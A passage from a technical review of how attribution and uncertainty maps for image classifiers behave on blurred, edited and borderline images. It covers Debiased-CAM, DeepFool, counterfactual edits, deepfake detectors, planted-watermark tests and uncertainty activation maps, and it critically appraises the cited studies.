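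The captioning network's maps were poor even at $\sigma = 1$, although Debiased-CAM raised their correlation with the clean maps at every level. Debiased-CAM networks trained for a single colour shift improved the correlation over the ordinary network by 16 per cent at the strongest orange shift and 6 per cent at the next strongest, but stayed within 2 per cent of it at all other shifts.

Zhang and colleagues expect the method to extend to low light, noise and motion blur, but they tested it only on Gaussian blur and colour. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports Geirhos and colleagues' finding that training on distorted images does not protect a network against types of distortion it has not seen. A network trained to preserve its map under blur may therefore fail to preserve it under noise.

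### What people made of the restored maps

In the first of two user studies, 32 people recruited online each marked the most important parts of ten sharp ImageNette photographs on a 5-by-5 grid. They then saw each photograph again, either unblurred or with weak ($\sigma = 16$) or strong ($\sigma = 32$) blur, next to three maps: the ordinary network's map of the sharp photograph, its map of the version shown, and the Debiased-CAM map.

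For blurred photographs, the ordinary map matched people's choices 20 to 44 per cent as well as the sharp photograph's map did, while Debiased-CAM's map matched them 70 to 84 per cent as well. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how well the map represented the label, the sharp photograph's map averaged 8.17. Debiased-CAM's map averaged between 6.07 and 7.32 depending on the blur, and the ordinary map between 2.80 and 4.89.

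The second study tested whether the maps helped people identify what was in the picture. Another 171 people each judged seven photographs from the same set, with one map at a time, and divided their confidence among ten possible labels. With weak blur, their error rate was 16.8 per cent with the ordinary map and 6.8 per cent with Debiased-CAM, and average confidence in the correct label rose from 77.2 to 85.4 per cent. With strong blur, people were right about 80 per cent of the time and the type of map made no clear difference. They still rated Debiased-CAM more helpful than the ordinary map, at 0.55 against −0.52 on a scale from −3 to 3.

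The evidence that people preferred the restored maps is much stronger than the evidence that the maps improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues set their significance threshold at p < 0.001 because they made many comparisons. The overall effect of map type on the ratings easily met this threshold, but the effects on correctness and confidence did not, with p-values of 0.03 to 0.04.

The choice of photographs also favoured Debiased-CAM. Zhang and colleagues picked ten photographs where the map for the sharp version highlighted the right object, but the ordinary map for the strongly blurred version visibly missed it. The maps always explained the correct label, even if the network would have misclassified the blurred photograph, so the studies do not show whether such maps help people notice a wrong prediction.

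Some participants said they simply trusted the map when the blur was strong. One thought a misleading map of a garbage truck made the picture clearer, and realized the map was in the wrong place only when the sharp photograph appeared.

### Does a restored map show what the network used?

If a network classifies a blurred image as a fish because of the man beside the fish, a faithful map highlights the man. A map that highlights the fish would look more sensible but would misrepresent the basis for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary map shows what the network relies on in the blurred image, but they object that it does not match people's expectations and directs them to irrelevant parts of the picture.

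They also argue that Debiased-CAM still explains the network. The added layers have no weights to adjust, so the map comes from the usual Grad-CAM formula, applied to the new network's own feature maps and gradients. Recognition improved as well, and they attribute this to the network learning from more important pixels.

This answers the objection that the network just produces a plausible map unrelated to its decision. But Grad-CAM shows where the late feature maps are active, and each of their cells usually draws on a large area of the photograph, so training could teach the network to produce strong activity at the fish's position partly in response to the man. The better labels are consistent with the network now using the fish, but they do not prove it, since the map penalty could have improved the features in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' two measures can't settle this either,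 because both compare the maps with the clean map. Covering the fish and the man in turn in the blurred photograph would show which of them the score depends on.

Debiased-CAM's maps also explain a new network. If a camera displayed one of these maps beside a label from its old classifier, the map would not explain that label.

Other work supports treating resemblance and faithfulness separately. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) tested eight ways of turning programs into images so that a network can classify malicious ones. The two methods with the most stable Grad-CAM maps under noise did poorly on faithfulness, while the one with the most faithful maps ranked seventh for stability. The trade-off is not strict, because another method did badly on both. In an extreme case from *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a constant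 map that ignored the image was perfectly stable under noise.

### Does the margin or the image quality better predict the change?

Several recent studies find that maps and predictions deteriorate together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested malaria classifiers, including a vision transformer, by comparing their Grad-CAM maps for clean and corrupted images of blood cells. The correlation between the two sets of maps stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as corruption increased, closely following the classifiers' confidence. Under mild noise, the maps kept the same main region but became fainter and more spread out.

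*AR2* (2025), which repairs convolutional networks by correcting their class activation maps on corrupted images, similarly reports that shifts in the maps correlate strongly with lost accuracy. But stronger corruption lowers image quality, confidence and accuracy together, so these results cannot show which of the three best predicts a change in the map.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* notes that relatively little work has examined vision transformers under common corruptions. Results from convolutional networks may not apply to transformers, since *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that Grad-CAM++ was stable under slight noise on a convolutional network but extremely unstable on one of the transformers it tested. Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, was very stable on that transformer, but its maps were nearly uniform.

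Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the two influences, because they plotted clean-map correlation against both confidence and the level of damage. The correlation generally rose with confidence and fell with damage, so each seems to help predict it. They did not measure which predicts it better, and confidence is only a rough substitute for the margin. The relationship also depended on the network. Debiased-CAM had much higher correlations than the other networks even at about 40 per cent confidence.

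Their colour experiment suggests that neither predictor is enough alone. Networks fine-tuned for a single colour shift performed within 2 per cent of the ordinary network on the shifted photographs, yet their clean-map correlation was 8 to 13 per cent lower. The networks recognised the same damaged photographs almost equally well, so the difference in correlation must have come from what each had learned to use.

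## How do small edits bring an image to the boundary, and what do they reveal?

Blur, noise and compression alter an image without regard to the classifier. An edit designed using the classifier's gradients can bring the image to the decision boundary with a much smaller change. Comparing the image before and after such an edit can also show what the decision depends on.

### How far away is the boundary?

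Suppose class $a$ has the highest score and class $b$ is a rival. Let $m = s_a - s_b$ be the margin between them and $w = \nabla s_a - \nabla s_b$ the difference between their gradients. A small edit $r$ changes the margin by about $w \cdot r$, the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. The length of an edit is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Of all edits with the same length, the one that runs directly against $w$ lowers the margin fastest, by $\lVert w \rVert$ per unit of length. The shortest edit that produces a tie therefore has a length of about

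$$d \approx \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

With a margin of 0.2 and a gradient difference of length 2, the boundary is about 0.1 away. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an edit of that length, spread evenly, would change each colour value by only 0.00026. That is about a fifteenth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image file, so saving the picture in that format would erase the edit.

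*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates this distance for every rival class and chooses the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If fox trails cat by 0.3, but the difference between their scores' gradients has length 6, the boundary with fox is only 0.05 away, half as far as the boundary with dog.

The formula is exact only if the scores are linear. In a real network, the slope of the margin changes along the path. If a slope of −2 weakens by 8 per unit of distance, the scores tie at 0.138 instead of 0.1, and if it steepens at the same rate, they tie at 0.085. If it weakens by 12 per unit, the margin never falls below 0.033, so this path misses the boundary.

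DeepFool therefore takes one step, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the label changes, which usually takes fewer than three steps. The procedure may miss the shortest edit, so the length of the edit it finds is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary.

These edits were very small for two networks trained on ImageNet, with average lengths of 0.19 and 0.27 per cent of the image's own length. For two networks that classify handwritten digits, the averages were 11 and 20 per cent. The averages cover whole test collections, so even images with large margins can be close to the boundary in pixel space. An image with a margin of 3.1 and a gradient difference of length 50 is 0.062 from the boundary, closer than the borderline image in the first example. A tiny edit that flips the label therefore doesn't show that the original decision was a near-tie.

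### Invisible edits and blends

A label-flipping edit of this kind is hard to interpret by eye because the picture looks unchanged. Gulshad (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, describes the change in words. The method uses the network's features to predict attributes such as "orange wing" for both the original and the edited photograph. In one example, when the edit changed the label of a red-winged blackbird, the predicted value for "orange wing" fell and the value for "red head", typical of the red-faced cormorant, rose. The attribution maps before and after the edit looked much alike.

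The bird's wing had not changed colour, so the attributes describe the network's response to the picture rather than the picture itself. The method illustrates the new label with real photographs of the other class that have similar attribute values. Gulshad argues that attribution maps do not separate similar species well because the difference may be an inconspicuous colour or a texture spread over much of the animal. A contrastive map might have changed more.

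Blending two images changes the whole image at once. If software mixes a cat photograph $x$ with a dog photograph $y$ as $(1-t)x + ty$, the difference between the cat and dog scores passes through zero as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, just as it does when blur changes a label. The scores need not tie at an even mixture. For example, if the difference falls linearly from +3.1 for the cat photograph to −1.0 for the dog photograph, they tie when the dog photograph makes up 76 per cent of the blend. With more than two classes, a third class may have the highest score somewhere in between.

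Blends are useful for making borderline images in a controlled way, like the blended digits Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to label. They are less useful for explaining a decision, because a half-and-half mixture of two photographs does not isolate any feature and looks like a double exposure, which the network has probably never seen in training. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness, because the straight line from a baseline to an image is also a series of blends.

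### Realistic edits as explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a realistic edited version of an image that the classifier labels differently from the original. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as finding the smallest change that would flip the prediction. A generative model trained to produce realistic images keeps the edit from becoming an invisible pattern of pixel changes.

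*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a photograph by mixing it with random noise and using a generative network to turn the mixture back into a clean picture. The classifier scores that picture, and the method uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the noisy version so that the next picture fits the target class better. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. A mask confines the changes to a small part of the image.

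Such an edit can show what kind of change matters, while an attribution map shows only where. For the borderline animal in the cat and dog table, the map gives the muzzle −1.4, but it does not show whether the muzzle's length, colour or texture counts against a cat. If shortening the muzzle produced a clear "cat" label, that would suggest that length matters. An edit can also add something absent from the image, such as stripes on a sorrel horse. A map explaining why the horse is not a zebra can only colour the flank where the stripes would be.

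Current methods almost always change the label. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports flip rates of 99.6 per cent for edits that add or remove a smile, 100 per cent for edits to apparent age, and between 99.9 and 100 per cent for edits between sorrel horse and zebra, Persian and Egyptian cat, and cougar and cheetah. FiRe flipped every chest X-ray in a test of edits involving a pacemaker, and it made 1,000 edited faces in under seven minutes. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), whose method works directly on pixels, also claims state-of-the-art realism and label switching.

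High flip rates do not show that the edits explain the classifier well, since invisible edits flip labels too. Researchers usually also test whether the edited images look realistic. On the three pairs of animals, CLEAR's images were more realistic than those of earlier methods that edit a compressed version of the image, but an older method, RCSB, did better still. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that previous evaluations focused on small changes and image quality. Neither measure tests whether the edit shows a person why the classifier chose its label.

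An edited picture also reflects the generative model. In CLEAR, the classifier's gradient often opposes the direction in which the generative model would change the picture, and the method weakens the conflicting part of the gradient. Removing that part entirely reduced the flip rate for smiles from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent, while keeping all of it made the pictures less realistic. Some details in an edited picture may therefore come from what the generative model has learned about typical zebras rather than from what is needed to change the classifier's decision.

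These edits also don't provide an independent check on an attribution map. CLEAR uses Grad-CAM to choose where it may edit, and FiRe uses averaged gradients. For smiles, CLEAR starts from the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values. If the edit then falls on the region the map highlights, that is partly because the map was used to choose where to edit.

The stopping rule makes a large difference for a borderline image. Suppose the target class starts at a probability of 0.45. Reaching 0.5 takes a change of 0.20 in its log-odds, while reaching FiRe's stopping point of 0.85 takes 1.93. Only about a tenth of the full change in log-odds is needed to flip the label, and the rest raises the classifier's confidence in the new label. A viewer who wants to know how small a change would have flipped the decision should see the image at 0.5 as well as the final one.

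### When a small part of the picture has been altered

*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that a local edit can change a photograph's meaning while leaving most of its pixels intact. If a detector of manipulated images averages evidence over the whole picture, evidence from the authentic part can nearly cancel evidence from the edit, a problem that ordinary classifiers rarely have.

Take a detector whose map has 100 cells and whose score is their average, as in the class activation map identity with no bias. Ten cells cover an edit and have a value of +6 for "edited". The other 90 have a value of −0.6. The score is

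$$\frac{10 \times 6 + 90 \times (-0.6)}{100} = +0.06$$

The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 0.515. The next table compares this case with variations, assuming that cropping the picture doesn't change the cell values.

| Picture | Score | Probability of "edited" | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit covers 10 of 100 cells | +0.06 | 0.515 | One strong region on a faint opposing background |
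| Edit covers 9 of 100 cells | −0.006 | 0.499 | Almost the same |
| First picture cropped to 50 cells, including the edit | +0.72 | 0.673 | The same strong region, with less background |
| Every cell has a value of +0.06 | +0.06 | 0.515 | Uniform and very faint |

The first and last pictures have the same borderline score, but the first picture's map clearly marks the edit, while the last picture has no strong evidence anywhere. With a threshold of 0.5, shrinking the edit by one cell reverses the decision without noticeably changing the map. The conflict measure of Opoku and Banahene is 0.95 for the first picture, close to its maximum, although the colours do not look like a patchwork. The doubt comes from how the detector combines the evidence, and a person looking at the map could reasonably ask for a closer look at the ten cells.

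A detector that used the highest cell value instead of the average would give the first picture a probability above 0.99. It would also flag an authentic photograph if a single cell got a high value by mistake. Some detectors examine patches separately, which involves the same trade-off.

### Do real detectors mark the edit?

The constructed detector responds to the edited region, but many real detectors respond to subtle traces that editing leaves across the whole image. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, in which a generative model replaces part of a picture. Common inpainting software compresses and reconstructs the entire image, which leaves traces even in regions it was not supposed to change. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited region, the accuracy of commercial detectors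 fell from above 90 to about 55 per cent, and that of a detector designed to avoid such biases fell from 97.6 to 58.4 per cent.

Before the restoration, a faithful map of such a detector might colour the whole picture instead of just the inserted object.

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained on fully synthetic images from many generators reliably recognised medium and large local edits. This fits the dilution in the constructed example, since small edits contribute less to an average. But the detectors also did well on inpainting that regenerates the picture, where a trace across the whole image could have helped them.

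*Explaining AI-Image Detection* tested standard attribution methods on local edits with a fixed detector and got a negative result. The paper limits this conclusion to its own task, because several methods have beaten a random baseline in similar tests on ordinary object classification. It also explains that a counterfactual edit would not settle the question, because repainting a region with a generative model adds the trace that the detector is built to detect. Neither a label nor a map can prove a picture authentic, since people who alter images may also try to mislead the software that checks them, and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that imperceptible changes can drastically alter a map.

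### Uncertainty in deepfake detectors

Users might be able to tell from a detector's uncertainty that a fake is unlike anything in the detector's training data. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, tested this on videos of faces altered by five programs. They ran each detector many times with slightly different weights and averaged the probabilities. They measured predictive uncertainty as the entropy of that average, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when "real" and "fake" are equally likely.

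Some detectors, such as ResNet18, learn directly from the pixels. FakeCatcher instead uses the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin. With all five programs in the training data, ResNet18 was 95.3 per cent accurate with an uncertainty of 0.037, and FakeCatcher was 95.8 per cent accurate with an uncertainty of 0.028. Kose and colleagues then left each program out of the training data in turn and tested the detectors on its output.

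| Program left out | ResNet18: accuracy | ResNet18: uncertainty | FakeCatcher: accuracy | FakeCatcher: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 97.8% | 0.074 | 96.1% | 0.143 |
| Face2Face | 91.3% | 0.179 | 70.3% | 0.219 |
| FaceShifter | 46.8% | 0.246 | 71.9% | 0.231 |
| FaceSwap | 18.3% | 0.193 | 83.4% | 0.225 |
| NeuralTextures | 70.9% | 0.252 | 67.9% | 0.215 |

Uncertainty rose in every case, which supports using it as a sign of unfamiliar material, but it was a poor guide to how often the detectors were wrong. ResNet18 did worst on FaceSwap, yet it was less uncertain there than on NeuralTextures, where it was right almost four times as often. Its average entropy on FaceSwap was 0.193, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for the predicted class. If that average is typical of single images, the detector was confidently wrong about most FaceSwap fakes, and few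 of them were borderline.

Kose and colleagues conclude that uncertainty correlates strongly with performance on unseen programs and that high uncertainty should trigger further checks. The table supports the recommendation for further checks better than the claim of a strong correlation. Their data contain no fakes made with diffusion models, and they leave such fakes as an open question.

### Planting a manipulation to test the map

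Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses to classify ordinary photographs. So in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned two labels to photographs of two similar bird species, then added a manipulation, such as a watermark, blur or colour shift, to all the photographs with one of the labels. A network could do much better than chance only by detecting the manipulation.

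Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of a map's attribution should fall within the region where the manipulation could appear. None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40 per cent of the picture, an average of 69 per cent of SHAP's attribution fell inside it, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

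The maps often located a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, even though its absence was the evidence for the other label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark as an object and return the other label by default when they find none. Methods that hide parts of an image can also remove a watermark more easily than create one. The map for a "no" decision may therefore be misleading even when the map for a "yes" is good.

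More visible manipulations did not generally get more attribution, except for watermarks with SHAP. If developers already suspect a particular watermark, they can simply compare the network's output with and without it. Attribution maps are most needed for artefacts nobody has thought of, and faint artefacts are the easiest to overlook.

*Feature salience* (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had it, so it helped to predict the label. In another it gave no information about the label, and in a third it appeared only after training. The study found that attribution depended on how much the watermark stood out, not on how informative it was. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use it to predict the label. The maps may still be faithful,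 because a network may respond to a conspicuous watermark that is useless for its task.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used artificial data labelled by simple logical rules. Every method they analysed sometimes missed some of the necessary information. To evaluate class activation maps, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes, some very small, on crowded cartoon backgrounds. Only the shape predicts the label and the networks are about 99 per cent accurate, so the paper assumes a correct map should highlight the shape alone.

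None of these tests selects borderline images, and highly accurate networks probably had large margins on most of the images tested. Zhou, Booth and colleagues advise developers to test an attribution method on a network guaranteed to use a known feature before applying it to the real network. For a manipulation detector, this trial could include original images and copies with known edits small enough to bring the score close to the threshold.

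## Can a map show where the model's doubt comes from?

The maps discussed so far explain a class score, a probability or a margin. For a borderline image, a user may instead want to know which parts make the classifier uncertain, and between which classes. Several methods are designed to map this uncertainty directly.

### Regions that could belong to two classes

Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), replace the single map with a list of "insecurities". Each one is a region of the image together with two classes that the region could support. Neither class has to be the predicted label. A photograph labelled "Pelagic Cormorant" had six insecurities, and only three included that class. One of the others covered the bird's black legs and fan-shaped black tail, which the common raven and the white-necked raven share.

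The method draws an attribution map for each class probability and another for a difficulty score, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for images that are harder to classify. At each location, it takes the three classes with the largest attributions from among the network's top five and forms all possible pairs. For a pair of classes $a$ and $b$, it multiplies three maps:

$$m^{(a,b)} = m^a \cdot m^b \cdot m^{\text{difficulty}}$$

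The product is large only where all three values are large. The locations where it exceeds a threshold form the region.

Because the method explains softmax probabilities, a region can support two classes only by counting against others. The next table shows this for the earlier example of a cat, a dog and a fox. The contributions to the scores are assumed to be gradients multiplied by feature values, and are then converted into contributions to the probabilities. The table leaves out the difficulty map.

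| Region | Cat probability | Dog probability | Fox probability | Classes it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | +0.16 | −0.36 | +0.20 | Cat or fox |
| Muzzle | −0.25 | +0.23 | +0.01 | Dog or, barely, fox |
| Coat | +0.13 | +0.11 | −0.24 | Cat or dog |

This list is informative, but it depends on the classifier having fox as another class. If cat and dog were the only classes, anything that raised one probability would lower the other by the same amount, so no region could support both. The method therefore suits problems with many similar classes better than a tie between two. Using class scores instead of probabilities would avoid the problem, since the coat adds 1.5 to both the cat and the dog score.

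### Do the regions match features that classes share?

Wang and Vasconcelos tested the method on the CUB-200 bird images and on ADE20K, which contains photographs of more than 1,000 kinds of scene. They used only the 100 test images with the highest difficulty scores in each dataset. Few tests of attribution methods select difficult images, although a high difficulty score does not guarantee a small margin.

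The correct answers came from human annotations. The bird photographs come with the positions of 15 body parts and descriptions such as eye colour. A part counted as ambiguous between two species if its descriptions for the two were among the most similar fifth of all combinations of part and species pair. In the scene images, an object such as a wall counted as ambiguous between two kinds of scene if it was common in both.

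On the birds, every version of the method clearly beat randomly chosen regions, whose precision was about 20 per cent. The evidence for the difficulty map was weaker on the scenes. The average overlap with the correct objects was 23.3 per cent without a difficulty map and 23.8 per cent when a second network, trained jointly with the classifier, supplied the difficulty score. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that the difficulty map is important, but the gain on the scenes is smaller than the variation they report for the version without it. Scores based on the classifier's own probabilities gave less overlap than using no difficulty map, with 21.8 per cent for one minus the highest probability and 20.7 per cent for entropy.

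The first of these scores, one minus the cat probability, has a weakness because it rises exactly where the cat probability falls, so its gradient map is the cat map with every sign reversed. If only positive values count, multiplying the two maps gives zero everywhere for any pair that includes the predicted class.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, extended the method to regions that could belong to three classes. Again, only the difficulty score from the second network improved on the version without a difficulty score. At the same recall, regions with three classes were more precise than regions with two. They suggest this is because three very similar species share many attributes. The regions were also fairly stable when the images were shifted by 1 to 10 pixels, as the average overlap between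 old and new regions was almost always above 75 per cent.

In a preliminary study, people recruited online saw one region and example photographs of five classes, then picked the two classes the region most likely belonged to. They chose the method's pair for 51.9 per cent of its regions and for 26.3 per cent of random crops of the same size.

All of these tests compare the regions with what people know about birds and scenes. They are good evidence that the regions show features that similar classes share, but weaker evidence that those features caused the network's uncertainty, because none of the tests altered a region to see whether the uncertainty changed.

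### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, draw separate maps for conflicting evidence, where a network finds strong evidence for several classes, and missing evidence, where it finds hardly any. Their method, the Uncertainty Activation Map, needs an evidential network, which returns an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each class instead of an ordinary score. With $K$ classes, the network's output becomes

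$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the missing evidence, which the paper calls vacuity. The beliefs and $u$ add up to 1. To get a probability for each class, the network divides $u$ equally among the classes and adds one share to each class's belief.

For a network with two classes, evidence of 1 for each class gives a belief of 0.25 in each and missing evidence of 0.5. Evidence of 10 for each gives a belief of 0.45 in each and missing evidence of 0.09. The probabilities are 50:50 in both cases. Softmax would also return 50:50 for two scores of 1 or two scores of 10, but its output wouldn't show which pair of scores produced it.

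The paper's third quantity is conflicting evidence, or dissonance. When only two classes have nonzero belief, its usual definition reduces to twice the smaller belief, which is 0.5 for the first example and 0.91 for the second.

Jeong and colleagues' main example is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, for which the network's belief is 0.35 for cat, 0.37 for dog and zero for the other eight classes. The missing evidence is 0.28, which corresponds to evidence of about 12.5 for cat and 13.2 for dog. The conflict is 0.70. Belief is slightly higher for dog, so the network would misclassify the photograph.

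### How the two maps work

The method starts with an attribution map for each class. Jeong and colleagues prefer FullGrad, which divides the output of a ReLU network exactly into contributions from the pixels and from the network's biases. They rescale each class's map to run from 0 to 1. If $G_k(x,y)$ is the rescaled value for class $k$ at position $(x,y)$, the map of missing evidence is

$$u(x,y) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\, G_k(x,y)$$

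The map of conflicting evidence uses only classes with a belief above 0.1. If there are two such classes, $i$ and $j$, its value at each position is

$$D = \left(1 - \frac{|G_i - G_j|}{G_i + G_j}\right)\cdot\frac{G_i + G_j}{2}\cdot\frac{b_i + b_j}{2}$$

The value is zero wherever either class has no attribution, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If more than two classes qualify, the method averages over all pairs. Ignoring the constant, the first two factors multiply to the smaller of the two attributions, so the formula simplifies to

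$$D = \frac{b_i + b_j}{2}\,\min(G_i, G_j)$$

The next table applies both formulas to the borderline animal from the cat and dog table, using the beliefs of 0.35 and 0.37 from the CIFAR-10 photograph.

| Region | Cat map, rescaled | Dog map, rescaled | Missing evidence | Conflicting evidence | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.08 | +1.6 |
| Muzzle | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.09 | −1.4 |
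| Coat | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict map is strongest on the coat, which supports both classes equally, but removing the coat's contributions would leave the margin at 0.2. The near-tie comes from the ears and the muzzle, which favour different classes and have about a third of the coat's value on the map. The conflict map therefore shows where the two classes share evidence, which helps explain why the picture does not separate them better. A contrastive map is better for finding the regions that push the decision in opposite directions.

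The map of missing evidence has a more serious problem. Its values are highest on the background, which has no attribution for either class. A blank wall would get a value of 1 in any photograph, even if the belief in "cat" were 0.99. The formula cannot distinguish a wall, which is irrelevant to both classes, from a muzzle too blurred to provide evidence. If one class has all the belief, the map is that class's attribution map with its high and low values reversed.

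The values also are not shares of the whole image's missing evidence. No position can have a value below the overall figure of 0.28, and the four regions average 0.64. Jeong and colleagues chose FullGrad because its attributions add up to the output, but the method rescales each class's map before combining the maps, which removes that property.

### A statue, a parachutist and a brain scan

In the cat photograph, the conflict map highlighted the face and upper body. The cat map focused on the face and the dog map covered the face and body, so the conflict map plausibly marks where they overlap.

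Another of Jeong and colleagues' examples fits the formula badly. The image shows a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty, and the network had no class for statues. The belief was 0.47 for parachute, mainly because of the parachutist, and 0.33 for church, mainly because of the statue. The paper reports minimal overlap between the two class maps but also describes conflict on both objects.

With these beliefs, the conflict map can reach at most 0.40, and only where both class maps are at their maximum. If the church map had a value of 0.05 on the parachutist, the conflict there could not exceed 0.02. Rescaling the conflict map for display could make such faint values look strong, or the class maps may overlap more than the description suggests. The image contains conflicting evidence, but in two different places, and the formula counts conflict only where evidence for both classes falls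 in the same place.

In its medical example, the paper uses a brain scan from a collection covering four stages of dementia. It gives beliefs of 0.49 for very mild dementia and 0.36 for mild dementia, and missing evidence of 0.37. These add up to 1.22, but by definition the total should be 1, so they cannot all be correct for one scan.

### What the pixel-removal test measured

Jeong and colleagues evaluated the maps by removing pixels in two orders, highest values first and lowest values first. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the removed pixels with the dataset average and measured the average change in the network's output during removal. Removing the highest values first should have the larger effect for belief and conflict, but the smaller effect for missing evidence. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, including versions of the maps that use Integrated Gradients or SHAP instead of FullGrad.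 The differences are as published and may not exactly match the other columns because of rounding.

| Map | FullGrad: highest first | FullGrad: lowest first | FullGrad: difference | Integrated Gradients: difference | SHAP: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.67 | 0.47 | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Missing evidence | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Conflicting evidence | 0.41 | 0.33 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

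All the differences have the expected sign, but the test provides little evidence about borderline images. Jeong and colleagues used up to 200 correctly classified images per class, choosing those with the highest belief. The cat with a belief of 0.37 for dog would have met neither condition. An image with a belief above 0.9 cannot have a second class above the 0.1 cutoff, so its conflict map is blank. Only five images in the whole handwritten-digit test and 33 of the brain scans had any conflict. Jeong and colleagues call their evaluation of the conflict map less comprehensive on those two datasets.

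The choice of images also weakens the result for missing evidence. When one class has nearly all the belief, ranking pixels by missing evidence is almost the same as ranking them by belief in reverse, so the second row of the table may largely repeat the first. The paper also reports that the values in that row are increases. Jeong and colleagues had expected the network's uncertainty to fall when they removed the regions with the most "missing evidence", but it rose, though more slowly than when they removed other regions.

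A similar doubt applies to the conflict map. A position gets a high value only if the winning class also has a high attribution there, so removing those pixels first tends to remove the animal before the background. The difference could be positive just because the map locates the animal.

The paper concludes that FullGrad is the most reliable basis for the maps. It reports an average difference for belief of 0.44 with FullGrad and 0.33 with both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and describes these as averages over all five datasets. However, these averages match the results for the individual datasets only if the brain scans, on which FullGrad did poorly, are left out. With all five datasets included, the averages are about 0.38 for FullGrad, 0.40 for Integrated Gradients and 0.38 for SHAP.

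Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the network calculates its beliefs once, from the whole picture, and the maps only spread these fixed numbers over the image. The network might output a belief of 0.9 for a dog's face alone and 0.3 for the partly hidden body alone, but the current maps cannot show this difference. They suggest dividing the image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each. That would measure the evidence in each region directly, but it would take 50 or more runs, and an isolated patch of fur is also unlike anything in the usual training data.

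### Does missing evidence measure model uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about whether evidential networks measure model uncertainty. Jeong and colleagues argue that they do, and that a single evidential network can replace an ensemble of networks. They cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues that used missing and conflicting evidence to recognise images from outside the training data.

The case against this view starts from how such networks learn. Training images come with labels, but nobody can label an image with the correct amount of evidence, so the amount depends on what the training penalty rewards. One standard penalty is the expected squared error. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, it equals

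$$\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}$$

With the probabilities held fixed, the second sum always shrinks as $S$ grows. For a 50:50 image, it falls from 0.045 at $S = 10$ to 0.005 at $S = 100$. The penalty therefore rewards more evidence even for an image that the network can't classify, however many similar images the training data contain. Developers add a second penalty to discourage unjustified evidence, and they choose its weight. The level of missing evidence then partly reflects that weight rather than how much the network has learned.

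Despite this argument, missing evidence may be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, which is enough for ranking them. The experiments in *Visualizing Uncertainty* give only limited support for this. Jeong and colleagues rotated a handwritten 9 in steps from 0 to 180 degrees and found high missing evidence throughout, which they read as a sign that the method recognises unfamiliar input. But the upright 9 at the start was an ordinary test image, and its missing evidence was already high, so the measure did not separate familiar from unfamiliar input in this experiment.

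Jeong and colleagues also trained the networks on noisy, shuffled, inverted and randomly rotated images, teaching them to treat every class as equally likely for these images. High missing evidence on a rotated digit may therefore be a learned response to rotation, and may not carry over to an unfamiliar object such as the zebra. A more direct test would be to train the same network on increasing numbers of ordinary photographs and check whether missing evidence falls, as model uncertainty should.

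### Attributing uncertainty in Bayesian models

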